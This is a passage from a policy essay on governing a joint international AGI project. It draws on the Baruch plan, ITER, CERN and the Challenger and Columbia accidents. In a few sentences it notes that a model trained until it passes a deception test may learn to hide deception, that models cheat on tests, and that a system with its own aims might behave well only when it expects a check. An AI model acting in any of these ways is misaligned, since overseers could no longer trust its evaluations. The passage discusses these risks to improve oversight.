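Members could make the deal more attractive by paying one another to keep it or punishing those who broke it. In the example, a government switches to keeping the deal when it puts the risk of catastrophe at 3.5%. Raising the value of joint restraint from 10 to 12 would lower that threshold to about 1.8%, and reducing the value of winning alone from 14 to 12 would have nearly the same effect. A government only moderately worried about catastrophe might then comply.

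Rewards would work best on countries that had little chance of building AGI themselves. China would be giving up a serious AI industry, and American leaders might value military superiority more than any payment the other members could offer. Rewards should also be things that a country would lose by leaving. A country that left could still use a cure for a disease that the project had published, but it would lose access to the project's models. Intelsat held its members partly in this way, by providing a service that few of them could match.

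The obvious sanction is to cut off the supply of chips. A country that depended on TSMC could lose most of its future compute by breaking the agreement. The threat would be weaker against China, which makes some chips itself and has obtained others from smugglers. Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, so a government thinking of leaving might expect them not to last. And they would have to stop the departing country's own project before it built superintelligence, because after that the country might have little to fear from a trade embargo.

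Sabotage could work faster. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a claimed attack that would cost as little as $20,000 and put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. The details are secret, so the claim is hard to assess. If it is roughly right, members could cheaply delay a rival project once they found it, and outsiders could do the same to the consortium. This would make the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose easier to carry out.

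Katzke and Futerman think strong enforcement would rarely be necessary, since no rational government would want to race if it believed others were holding back. The prospect of conflict might be enough to deter any government that still wanted to. Their argument may hold only while both sides remain confident in the deal.

### The plan of 1946

The United States once offered to put a dangerous technology, atomic energy, under an international monopoly. In January 1946 the Secretary of State asked a committee to propose a policy. His deputy, Dean Acheson, led it with David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Oppenheimer led the consultants who did most of the work, and they finished the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March.

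The consultants thought that inspections alone would fail. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own the world's uranium and run every mine, refinery and plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could still operate ordinary power stations. Any national enrichment plant would be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to work out what its owner intended. An AGI monopoly would have a similar advantage, because any large training run outside the project would break the rules. (A simple cap would offer this too.)

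The plan also depended on the consultants' mistaken belief that nobody could make weapons from the "denatured" fuel the authority would supply to power stations. The United States would hand over its facilities in stages, with the bombs last, and the report did not say when American bomb production would stop. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that enforcement relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

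President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He had refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and had changed it substantially. He left mining and refining to private industry and wanted swift punishment for violators, with no veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union would have to allow a survey of its uranium before the Americans revealed anything comparable.

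Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, saw why Moscow would object to the American order too. The Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and Baruch's plan would make it reveal both before Washington decided whether to continue.

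Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto, though it probably mattered little. Critics pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could act against it anyway, even by going to war. In December ten members of the commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice killed it. The United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, and by 1959 it and the Soviet Union had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them.

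Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each probably have been enough. Better diplomacy would not have saved the plan. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb and seems not to have feared an arms race. Many American officials valued their monopoly and expected it to last for years. In terms of the payoff example, neither side believed racing was dangerous enough to make restraint the better choice.

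A shared fear might not have been enough either. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspections could have satisfied the Americans without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival, because inspections would also have shown American bombers where to strike. This is a problem for Katzke and Futerman's theory, which treats a shared understanding of the danger as the main requirement. Katzke and Futerman reply that governments would accept losing some secrets if the danger was great enough, but the American and Soviet governments never came close to testing that in 1946.

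Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a deal might have been possible if the two powers had been equally strong, or had cared much more about the long-term dangers of an arms race. They also warn against drawing firm conclusions from one case. Most of the differences between that case and an AGI agreement would make agreement harder. Governments controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead in AI and sell it worldwide. Governments had also seen what happened to Hiroshima, but they may have to act on AI before they have seen a comparable disaster. Still, it is encouraging that such a radical plan became official American policy within a year of the first bomb.

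The dispute over stages offers the most practical lesson for a consortium, which is that each step should require similar sacrifices from both sides and leave neither much worse off if the other then quits. Brundage's proposal to begin with small, matching contributions of compute meets this standard better than a proposal that requires a full inventory of one side's chips at the start.

### Trust and chips in 2026

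The United States and China do not yet seem to share the belief that would make a deal stable. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers are more interested in using AI as a practical tool and are not aiming for AGI. If so, China might be fairly willing to give up superintelligence. But a government that does not expect superintelligence soon has little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

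American statements have mostly been about winning. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) said it was essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, a few weeks before the company asked for a verifiable way to pause. In June, The Washington Times (2026) reported that Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, had accused China of a covert campaign against American data centres and asked for a federal investigation. Even if the accusation is wrong, a senior senator's belief in it matters because a formal treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate's votes.

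America's large lead in computing power makes agreement harder. It encourages Washington to think it could win a race, as American officials thought in 1946. For Beijing, a freeze could mean accepting second place permanently.

The two governments might not agree on how large the gap is. Abecassis and colleagues counted 231,000 H100-equivalents in China in October 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total, and its median estimate of their number implies a total of about two million H100-equivalents by the end of that year. The two figures probably cover different things, but with a ninefold difference between them, inspectors would have a lot of work to do before they could say what share of China's chips they had found.

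IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends using the AI dialogue between the United States and China to prepare for verification. It also wants the United States to tighten its chip controls and extend its lead, which would give the United States more time but give China more reason to doubt American intentions. IFP further recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring compute abroad. They can do this without China's consent, and arms control treaties since the 1970s have protected similar monitoring by forbidding each side to interfere with it.

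## Bureaucratic drift in international organisations

Even if every member kept the deal, the project might do its job badly. An organisation with many state owners needs their agreement on budgets, sites, suppliers and senior appointments, and any of them can hold up a decision while it bargains for something else. The owners also want different things, which makes it hard for staff to know what counts as success. Bureaucratic drift occurs when an organisation's procedures, its survival or the interests of its staff and members gradually replace its stated purpose.

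### How rules become ends

Scholars of international relations used to assume that international organisations served their members reasonably well, because otherwise the members would leave. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), the political scientists Barnett and Finnemore objected that nobody had tested this assumption. They knew of no detailed study that had found an international organisation to be a passive tool of its members.

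Following the sociologist Max Weber, they argue that people obey officials partly because the officials apply impersonal rules and partly because they know more than anyone else. Officials have most influence when their decisions look purely technical. The World Bank shaped development policy far more than its share of aid money would explain, because for decades it employed many of the leading experts. At the UN's refugee agency, the UNHCR, staff help to define who counts as a refugee, which can be a matter of life and death. The staff of an AGI consortium would decide which capabilities counted as dangerous, and few member governments would have experts able to argue with them.

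Officials need standard procedures for complicated work, but they may come to serve the procedures instead of the purpose. One observer of the World Bank reported that its staff drew up development goals to fit the data they already collected. UN officials came to treat elections as the sign of a successful peace mission and held them even where the evidence suggested it was too early. In Bosnia, according to Barnett and Finnemore, elections ratified the ethnic cleansing that outside powers had intervened to prevent. An AGI project might keep running its official safety tests in the same way long after the results had stopped being informative.

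Departments may also disagree about what the organisation is for. UNHCR's lawyers have tended to insist on refugees' rights, while its regional bureaus have been more willing to risk sending people home if that would satisfy member states or help a peace agreement. Alignment researchers and the managers who deal with member governments could disagree in a similar way. Barnett and Finnemore describe other mechanisms, including isolation from criticism and the gradual acceptance of growing risk.

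They expect these problems to be worse where the mission is vague, feedback is weak and one profession dominates. An AGI monopoly would probably meet all three conditions. There is no agreed definition of safe AGI, the project would have no competitor whose work could reveal its mistakes, and most of its senior staff would be machine learning researchers.

Barnett and Finnemore chose cases to illustrate their theory, so their article is better evidence that drift can happen than that it usually does. They also recognise that bureaucratic culture is only one of four possible sources of failure.

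| | Cause inside the organisation | Cause outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Material interests | Departments compete for money, staff and territory | Member states disagree, or block the best policy |
| Culture | Rules and professional habits become ends | The wider world expects contradictory things, or values the organisation mainly as a symbol |

The remedy for bureaucratic drift depends on its cause. More supervision by member states might restrain self-serving staff, but it would make the drift worse if the states were causing it.

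### ITER

ITER, an experimental nuclear fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is probably the most discouraging precedent for a consortium. It is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, to show that fusion could work on an industrial scale. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States, so it includes the rivals that a worldwide AGI project would need.

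Europe contributes almost half of ITER's construction, and the other six members split the rest equally, at about 9% each. Nuclear Engineering International reports that nine-tenths of the contributions are finished components, systems or buildings rather than money. Each member has a "domestic agency" that orders its share, mostly from companies at home. Governments wanted their own industries to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so they divided up even single components. Europe is making five of the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot gas, and South Korea has made the other four. In 2022 ITER's managers disclosed defects in the edges where workers have to weld the sectors together.

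The central staff therefore have to assemble parts they did not buy, from suppliers they cannot dismiss. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* reports that an official management assessment in 2013 called ITER's leadership "weak" and found that it lacked urgency. The assessors said the central staff did not see their own success as dependent on the domestic agencies' success, and should. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the energy department could not set a firm budget for the US share, partly because the international schedule was unreliable. ITER (2014) announced that the members had accepted all of the 2013 assessment's recommendations in February 2014, including changes to how their own council worked. A new director general took over the following year and set up a joint board with the heads of the domestic agencies.

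When the members signed their agreement in 2006, they hoped to produce a first plasma (the hot gas in which fusion happens) in 2016. The next three plans pushed that date back.

| Plan | First operation | First experiments with deuterium and tritium, the real fusion fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | November 2019 | March 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

ITER's main experiments were about 17 years away in 2010 and still 15 years away in 2024. The 2010 dates come from Nuclear Engineering International's *ITER schedule approved, first plasma due by 2019*, and the later ones from ITER (2024).

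Costs are harder to track because each member pays its own suppliers. The technology site TechSpot gives an original price of around $5 billion and a later one of more than $22 billion. But in a 2025 report, the European Court of Auditors put the cost of Europe's part alone at €25.8 billion, up from €21.2 billion a year earlier.

ITER's managers blame its delay on the pandemic, the difficulty of building unprecedented components, over-optimistic planning, and quality problems that they trace partly to "project culture". Some of these problems could have occurred under any owner. ITER's main magnets, for example, will store almost 40 times as much energy as the previous record holder. No single country has built a comparable machine, so nobody can say how much of the delay comes from having seven members.

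ITER's 2016 plan is a clearer case of drift. It aimed to reach first plasma as quickly as possible, even though the parts that absorb heat and protect the vessel would not be ready. That would have allowed only a brief, low-energy test, followed by years of further assembly. Pietro Barabaschi, the present director general, called that milestone "rather symbolic", as quoted in Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. The 2024 plan replaced it with a later start using a more complete machine.

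Work has gone better since then. ITER (2025) reported that the project was slightly ahead of the new schedule and under budget. In July 2026 workers installed the sixth vessel sector almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The recent nine-year extension makes the schedule easier to keep, but managers missed earlier schedules that were also generous.

ITER has at least held together. The United States left in the late 1990s, during the design stage, but rejoined in 2003. Russia still takes part despite European sanctions, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) describes how Europe still relies on Russian expertise and technology. Contributions in kind may have slowed the project while making it harder for members to leave or be expelled. The designers of an AGI consortium might face the same choice between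 speed and stability.

### Why CERN did better

CERN also belongs to its member states, and its record is much better. Since 1954 it has built several of the world's leading particle accelerators. The largest, the Large Hadron Collider, was late and over budget, but by far less than ITER. A 2001 review found that it would cost about 480 million Swiss francs more than the 2.6 billion approved, an overrun of 18%. The collider started up in 2008, three years behind schedule, and broke down nine days later. By 2012 physicists had used it to find the Higgs boson, the particle they most wanted to find.

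One reason is that CERN's members contribute cash, in proportion to national income, and CERN's own managers decide what to buy. The managers take some account of nationality. If a company from a country that has won too little work bids within 20% of the lowest offer, it can win the contract by matching that offer. This spreads the work around without costing CERN much. Contributions in kind can also succeed. Laboratories in dozens of countries built parts of the collider's detectors, but CERN had a single experienced staff on an established site to fit everything together.

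An AGI consortium could copy these arrangements but not CERN's purpose. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public, so members have little to steal and little to gain by leaving with what they have learned. CERN also had competition from physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, who searched for the Higgs boson with a rival accelerator until 2011, and everyone could compare the results.

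Even CERN might be accused of fitting its goals to its skills. Its managers want to follow the Large Hadron Collider with a collider 91 kilometres around, at a cost of about 15 billion Swiss francs. They have scientific reasons, though critics doubt that it would find anything new. But an organisation full of accelerator builders was unlikely to propose that it stop building accelerators. The staff of an AGI project would similarly tend to recommend a larger model, and a mistake there could do much more harm than a disappointing experiment.

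### Authority and brittleness

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of other international bodies to weigh the pros and cons of a central one for AI. They were considering a regulator rather than a joint laboratory, but much of their analysis applies because a consortium with a monopoly would have to regulate everyone else.

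A central body has more authority than several separate ones. The World Trade Organization is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. A central body is also more efficient, because it needs only one secretariat and poorer countries can afford to attend its meetings. Separate bodies can work against one another. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries switched to hydrofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, but these are powerful greenhouse gases and became a problem for climate negotiators.

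The drawback is that agreement is slow, and it tends to get slower as the number of members grows. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expect agreement to be especially hard where a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or where companies know more than governments, and both are true of AI.

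A central body can also be brittle, unable to adapt when the problem changes. Lobbyists need to influence only one institution. If the body fails in public, it may discredit better proposals, and if it survives without achieving much, it may block them. Cihon and colleagues warn of a "brittle dinosaur" with symbolic value but little effect, and consider a badly designed central body worse than none.

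Regular renegotiation and rules that expire are two suggested remedies for drift, and MacAskill's plan for an AGI coalition includes both. However, an expiry date can cause trouble for a project that is running late. ITER's founding agreement ends in 2042 and its council can extend it by ten years, to 2052, but the project's 2024 plan runs until 2059. The European auditors list members refusing to sign an extension as one of the project's legal risks. In an AGI project, a member could use such a deadline to demand more power or a faster pace.

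### When slowness helps

Some people would welcome a slow AGI project. In the online discussion of Hadshar and Davidson's essay, one participant thought it had missed the most important effect of centralisation, that it would probably slow AI progress massively. They cited fusion, where many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until funders concentrated on large tokamaks, the doughnut-shaped design that ITER uses. Another participant replied that fusion was waiting for better magnets and materials, and that its difficulty more likely caused centralisation than resulted from it. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody knows what the neglected designs would have achieved.

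The Manhattan Project is weak evidence that a single AGI project would move quickly. It was fast, but hardly anyone in the West had been spending money on a bomb before it, so it did not replace a competitive industry, whereas an AGI project would replace one. An AGI project might train larger models by pooling its members' chips and still produce fewer new ideas than several companies trying different approaches.

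The safety of a slow project depends on whether a ban on rival projects works. If it does, a delay of several years gives researchers more time, and the main drawback is that the benefits of AGI arrive later. If rivals keep working, the delay could be disastrous. ITER's 2024 plan put back its main experiments by four years. Ho and colleagues cite a rate at which compute requirements fall tenfold every two years, so after a delay that long, a rival would need only a hundredth of the compute to match a system that the consortium could have trained at the start. ITER faces a milder form of this problem, since the European auditors warn that competing fusion projects could make it less relevant.

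A project can be slow without being cautious. ITER's engineers spent much of the lost time waiting for parts and repairing them rather than doing extra safety checks planned from the start. An AGI consortium could take two years to choose a site for its data centre and then feel pressure to save time on testing.

### Work in proportion to payment

*Juste retour*, French for "fair return", is the principle that each member's companies should receive work in proportion to what the member pays. The European Space Agency measures this with a ratio:

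return coefficient = share of contracts ÷ share of contributions.

A country that pays 15% of the budget and wins 9% of the contracts has a coefficient of 0.6. To bring it up to 1, managers have to give that country's companies contracts worth another 6% of the budget, whether or not they are the best choice.

The fair-shares rule makes it easier for a minister to defend the expense at home, but in an AGI project it could also spread secrets. Managers could safely hand out contracts for buildings, cooling equipment and power supplies, but governments would probably care more about the training methods, the weights and the research jobs. Every additional site with access to these would need guards and vetted staff, and would give thieves another way in. Some dispersal is desirable because it makes it harder for the host to seize everything. But the founders would want to choose the sites for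 their security, and the rule would give them a reason to choose sites according to each member's share instead.

Members may keep bargaining over their shares long after a project is founded. When ITER's new design called for 48 more gyrotrons, devices that heat the plasma with powerful microwaves, the European agency offered to supply up to 16 of them in return for paying less cash. The offer may well have been sensible, but it was meant partly to strengthen European industry, so it did not depend purely on who made the best gyrotrons.

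### When members want the products more

An AGI project's products would be much more valuable than ITER's. Members might receive new medicines, income, military advice, and jobs where they had built data centres. A government that relied on these would have reason to vote for the next model and against a director who wanted to delay it. Members could weaken the safety mandate without openly abandoning it, by appointing a more accommodating director or giving the safety department a little less money each year.

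Something similar happened at the International Whaling Commission, which states founded in 1946 to conserve whales so that the industry could continue. Most of its early members were whaling nations, and they put the next season's catch ahead of their long-term interest in restraint. For years they set catch limits too high for the whales to recover, and they were slow to act on their own scientists' warnings in the early 1960s. By the time they agreed to protect blue whales, few were left.

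Formal safeguards can also stay in place while overlooking major risks. The European agency for ITER kept a risk register, but outside auditors with access to the accounts found that it did not adequately show the main risks of the 2024 plan, such as members refusing to extend the agreement or Europe being unable to pay. The agency accepted this and said it was working to include them, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*. An AGI project would need a similar outside auditor, with access to much more sensitive material.

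### Contracting the work out

Supporters of a coalition can reply that it need not resemble ITER. Under MacAskill's plan, as in Intelsat's early years, members would set the main rules and hire an existing company to do the work. The company would already have staff, a working laboratory and managers who could choose suppliers without asking nine governments. If the contract had no rule about national shares, the company could keep its most sensitive work in a few places.

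This would probably avoid most of the delays that ITER's reviewers described, because one organisation would be in charge of the whole job and could replace a supplier that failed. Using contractors would not be enough on its own, since companies build most of ITER's parts too.

But if the consortium contracted the work out to an American company, members would give up much of what made a joint project attractive. Their own scientists would learn less, and their voters would see most of the money go to that company. Members would also have trouble judging its work. Barnett and Finnemore treat expertise as a source of power, and here the company would have it. ITER's European agency already depends heavily on outside service providers, and the auditors criticised it for neglecting the risk that it could not recruit or keep people with the right skills. A consortium without such people might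 have to rely on the contractor's own judgement of whether its system was safe.

The members could hire a second company to check the first, or divide the work between two developers and compare their results. Both options would cost more and expose the project's secrets to more people. Dividing the work would also bring back some of the competition that the project was meant to end. With only one contractor, the members could threaten to cancel the contract, but they might have nobody else able to take over.

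## Insularity and the acceptance of danger

NASA relied on a contractor's judgement in this way on 27 January 1986, the night before it launched the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. NASA objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

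In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) explains how experienced people came to launch the space shuttle through a process she calls normalisation of deviance. People depart from a safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions they treat the departure as normal. The staff of an AGI project might come to accept warning signs from their systems in the same way. This would be more likely if the project were insular, meaning closed to outside criticism and information.

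### How burnt seals became acceptable

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings at each joint had to hold in the burning gas, with the second as a backup for the first. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. But in a 1977 test, pressure bent the metal parts of the joint apart instead of pressing them together. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called the design unacceptable. Thiokol thought the problem was minor, and nobody redesigned the joint.

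Vaughan found that NASA then repeatedly went through the same cycle. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, the danger was officially acknowledged, the evidence was reviewed, the risk was officially accepted, and the shuttle was launched. In February 1984, for example, gas burned the main ring in two joints. Thiokol's engineers calculated that the gas could never burn deeper than 0.090 inches (2.3 millimetres), and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory test. NASA approved the next flight on the basis of that margin of about 5%.

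Burnt rings had been a fault, but now there was a permitted amount of burning. When reviewers looked at later damage, they asked whether it was within past experience, and no longer whether the joint worked as its designers had intended. Inspectors found erosion, soot or signs of heat on two of the first nine flights and on twelve of the next fifteen. These were the main steps:

| Flight | Joint temperature | Damage | Response |
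|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 70°F | Main ring burned 0.053 inches deep | Nobody raised it at the review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | 57°F | Main rings burned in two joints | NASA accepted some erosion on future flights |
| January 1985 | 53°F | Soot past the main ring in several joints; heat reached a backup ring | Thiokol called it "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | 75°F | A main ring burned 0.171 inches deep and never sealed; its backup also burned | NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it six times |
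| October 1985 | 75°F | Soot past the main ring in two joints | Nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| January 1986 | 58°F | Main rings burned in two joints | The review papers for Challenger did not mention the O-rings |
| Challenger, 28 January 1986 | 31°F | Gas escaped through a joint | The shuttle broke apart |

The April 1985 burn was almost twice as deep as the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, that this should have cast doubt on the whole analysis. Mulloy replied that the ring had been faulty from the start and that a weak leak test had missed the fault, so NASA had made the test stronger.

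The leak test was part of the problem. Technicians pumped air between the two rings to check that they sealed, and the air blew holes in the putty that protected the rings from heat. After NASA raised the test pressure, the rings were damaged much more often. Safety tests for AI could backfire in a similar way. If developers keep training a model until it passes a test for deception, they may teach it to hide the deception.

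In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close its file on the problem, although nobody had solved it. When a commissioner asked the engineer who had drafted the request why he had done so, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

### The teleconference of 27 January

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature in Florida would fall well below freezing overnight. On the coldest previous launch, at a joint temperature of 53°F (12°C), an alarming amount of soot had got past the main rings. Laboratory tests had shown that cold rubber was slow to spring back into a widening gap. At 100°F a ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes. In flight, engineers could rely on the backup ring to seal only in roughly the first sixth of a second.

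That evening the engineers presented their charts by telephone to managers at Marshall and at the launch site. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. According to testimony before the commission, George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it.

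Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they realised that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend launching. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke. The officials with the final say on the launch never heard about the argument.

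Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers could not prove it, partly because one of the warmest flights had also let soot past the rings. The managers had compared only the flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen that the joints between segments had suffered on all four launches below 65°F and on only three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been

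(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.3%.

This slightly overstates the case, because it uses a dividing line chosen after the fact. But the data were good enough to justify a delay, and nobody had put them together.

### Gamblers or careful engineers?

The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the commission, called NASA's decision making "a kind of Russian roulette". Each time the shuttle came back safely, managers concluded that the risk was lower than they had thought and relaxed their standards a little.

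Vaughan disagrees. She writes, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, that engineers and managers alike had persuaded themselves, through analysis and successful flights, that it was safe to continue. She calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment", and it didn't require anyone to break a rule. Even Boisjoly testified that some laboratory results had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal weather.

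Some insiders were much less comfortable. Boisjoly warned his managers in July 1985 that a failure could kill people. In October another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report on the stalled repair work with the word "HELP!" Ebeling thought the company should stop shipping boosters, but admitted that he had not told the right people. The commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer, a less innocent motive than Vaughan's theory suggests. Her theory explains the four years of flying with damaged seals better than it explains the managers' change of recommendation in the last half hour.

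It also explains why senior officials knew so little. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for how an organisation's layers hide information without anyone intending to. In February 1985, for example, an 18-page analysis of the O-rings had shrunk to a single chart by the time it reached the top-level review, and the chart did not mention temperature. The directors of an AGI project would also depend on summaries. Hiring conscientious people would not solve this, because each could shorten a report reasonably and still leave out the important part.

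### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The design rules did not allow foam to hit the shuttle, but it had done so on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

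The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". After the Challenger accident, NASA spent 32 months redesigning the booster joint, which never caused another accident. It also created a safety office at its headquarters, but without the direct authority that the commission investigating Challenger had recommended. Each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. Over the decade before Columbia, the shuttle programme's budget fell by about 40% in real terms. By 2003, as before Challenger, managers were too relaxed about anomalies and under pressure to keep to a schedule, and the safety staff were silent.

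NASA was insular as well, although it did most of its work in public. After the moon landings, many of its staff thought of it as a "perfect place" that knew best how to fly people in space, and they tended to reject the frequent criticism from outside. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that if each flight had a 98% chance of success, NASA had an even chance of losing a shuttle within 34 flights (0.98³⁴ ≈ 50%). A White House panel warned the following year that another loss was likely. NASA flew safely 87 times after Challenger, and in 2001 a senior NASA official testified that the risk had fallen by more than a factor of five.

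According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia report that compares the accidents, so the two investigations are not entirely independent evidence for her theory. But the basic facts do not depend on her interpretation. Before each accident, NASA had flown for years with a known fault, and that fault killed the crew.

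### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually produce a disaster however well people manage them. He meant systems such as nuclear power plants, whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and where one failure leads to the next too quickly for operators to step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

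Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more optimistic. They studied "high-reliability organisations", which seemed to do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. Air traffic controllers keep thousands of flights apart every day. On aircraft carriers, crews with an average age of about twenty launch and land jets on a crowded deck. The researchers credited overlapping checks, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and a rule that even junior sailors may stop a landing. In one well-known case, a sailor reported losing a tool on the deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The commander diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land while the crew searched for it, and publicly praised the sailor to the crew the next day.

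The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to support the optimists, but Sagan found a long list of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear. The alarm reached an airfield in Wisconsin as an order to take off, and pilots in nuclear-armed fighters started towards the runway before an officer could stop them. In 1968 a bomber with four hydrogen bombs crashed near an early-warning radar in Greenland. Its flight was partly meant to help detect an attack, by confirming whether the radar was still there if the signal failed. If the bomber had hit the radar, the result might have looked like such an attack.

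Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. He also found that military commands often explained such incidents away to protect their reputations, which limited what they learned. But Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because its supporters can always say that an accident has not happened yet. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so they could not show that others would succeed by copying them.

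The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on both schools and compared NASA with the US Navy's submarine safety programme. The Navy set up the programme after it lost the submarine Thresher in 1963, and has never lost a submarine certified under it. So an organisation can stay careful for decades, at least with a technology it understands well.

### What an AGI project would lack

Many times a day, aircraft carrier crews find out within seconds whether a landing has gone well. An AGI project would also see many small failures, such as models that cheat on tests, but it would learn much less about the worst ones. AIChE's *Self evaluation tool*, written for chemical engineers, notes that disasters are so rare that most organisations never have the "educating" experience of one.

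A good record is therefore weak evidence of safety. If a project has trained *n* generations of a system without disaster, the largest risk per generation that it cannot rule out with 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last, this gives 12%. For ten generations of AI, it gives 26%. The second figure assumes that the risk stays the same, but each new system would be more capable than the last.

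High-reliability organisations also know most of the ways their work can go wrong, whereas AI researchers are still arguing about this. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes a paper by Anthropic researchers which claims that frontier systems will fail unpredictably rather than by coherently pursuing the wrong aims. Kinne thinks the claim needs closer scrutiny before it influences policy. The two kinds of failure call for different precautions. Inspectors could find burnt O-rings after a shuttle flight, and frequent checks might catch an AI system's random errors, but a system with its own aims might behave well whenever it expected a check.

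The reporting of mistakes is the area a project could improve most. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system in which pilots and air traffic controllers report errors and near misses, usually in return for some protection from penalties. An AGI project could copy this and reward people who report problems, as the carrier's commander did. But it would have to reconcile the system with its secrecy rules. Under the MAGIC proposal, scientists could go to prison for disclosing secrets. A researcher unsure whether warning a member government counted as disclosure might well say nothing.

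### How a closed project would lose its critics

NASA became insular without much secrecy. An AGI project would begin with guarded sites, security clearances and a ban on discussing work with outsiders. Its staff might spend years talking about AI only with people who had already decided the project was worth joining.

A clearance also gives managers a way to remove critics. Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb in 1949. When officials moved to withdraw his clearance a few years later, they included his opposition to the bomb among the charges. The Atomic Energy Commission based its final decision in 1954 on his character and associations, but other government scientists could still conclude that dissent put their own clearances at risk. In 2022 the US government annulled the decision because the process had been flawed.

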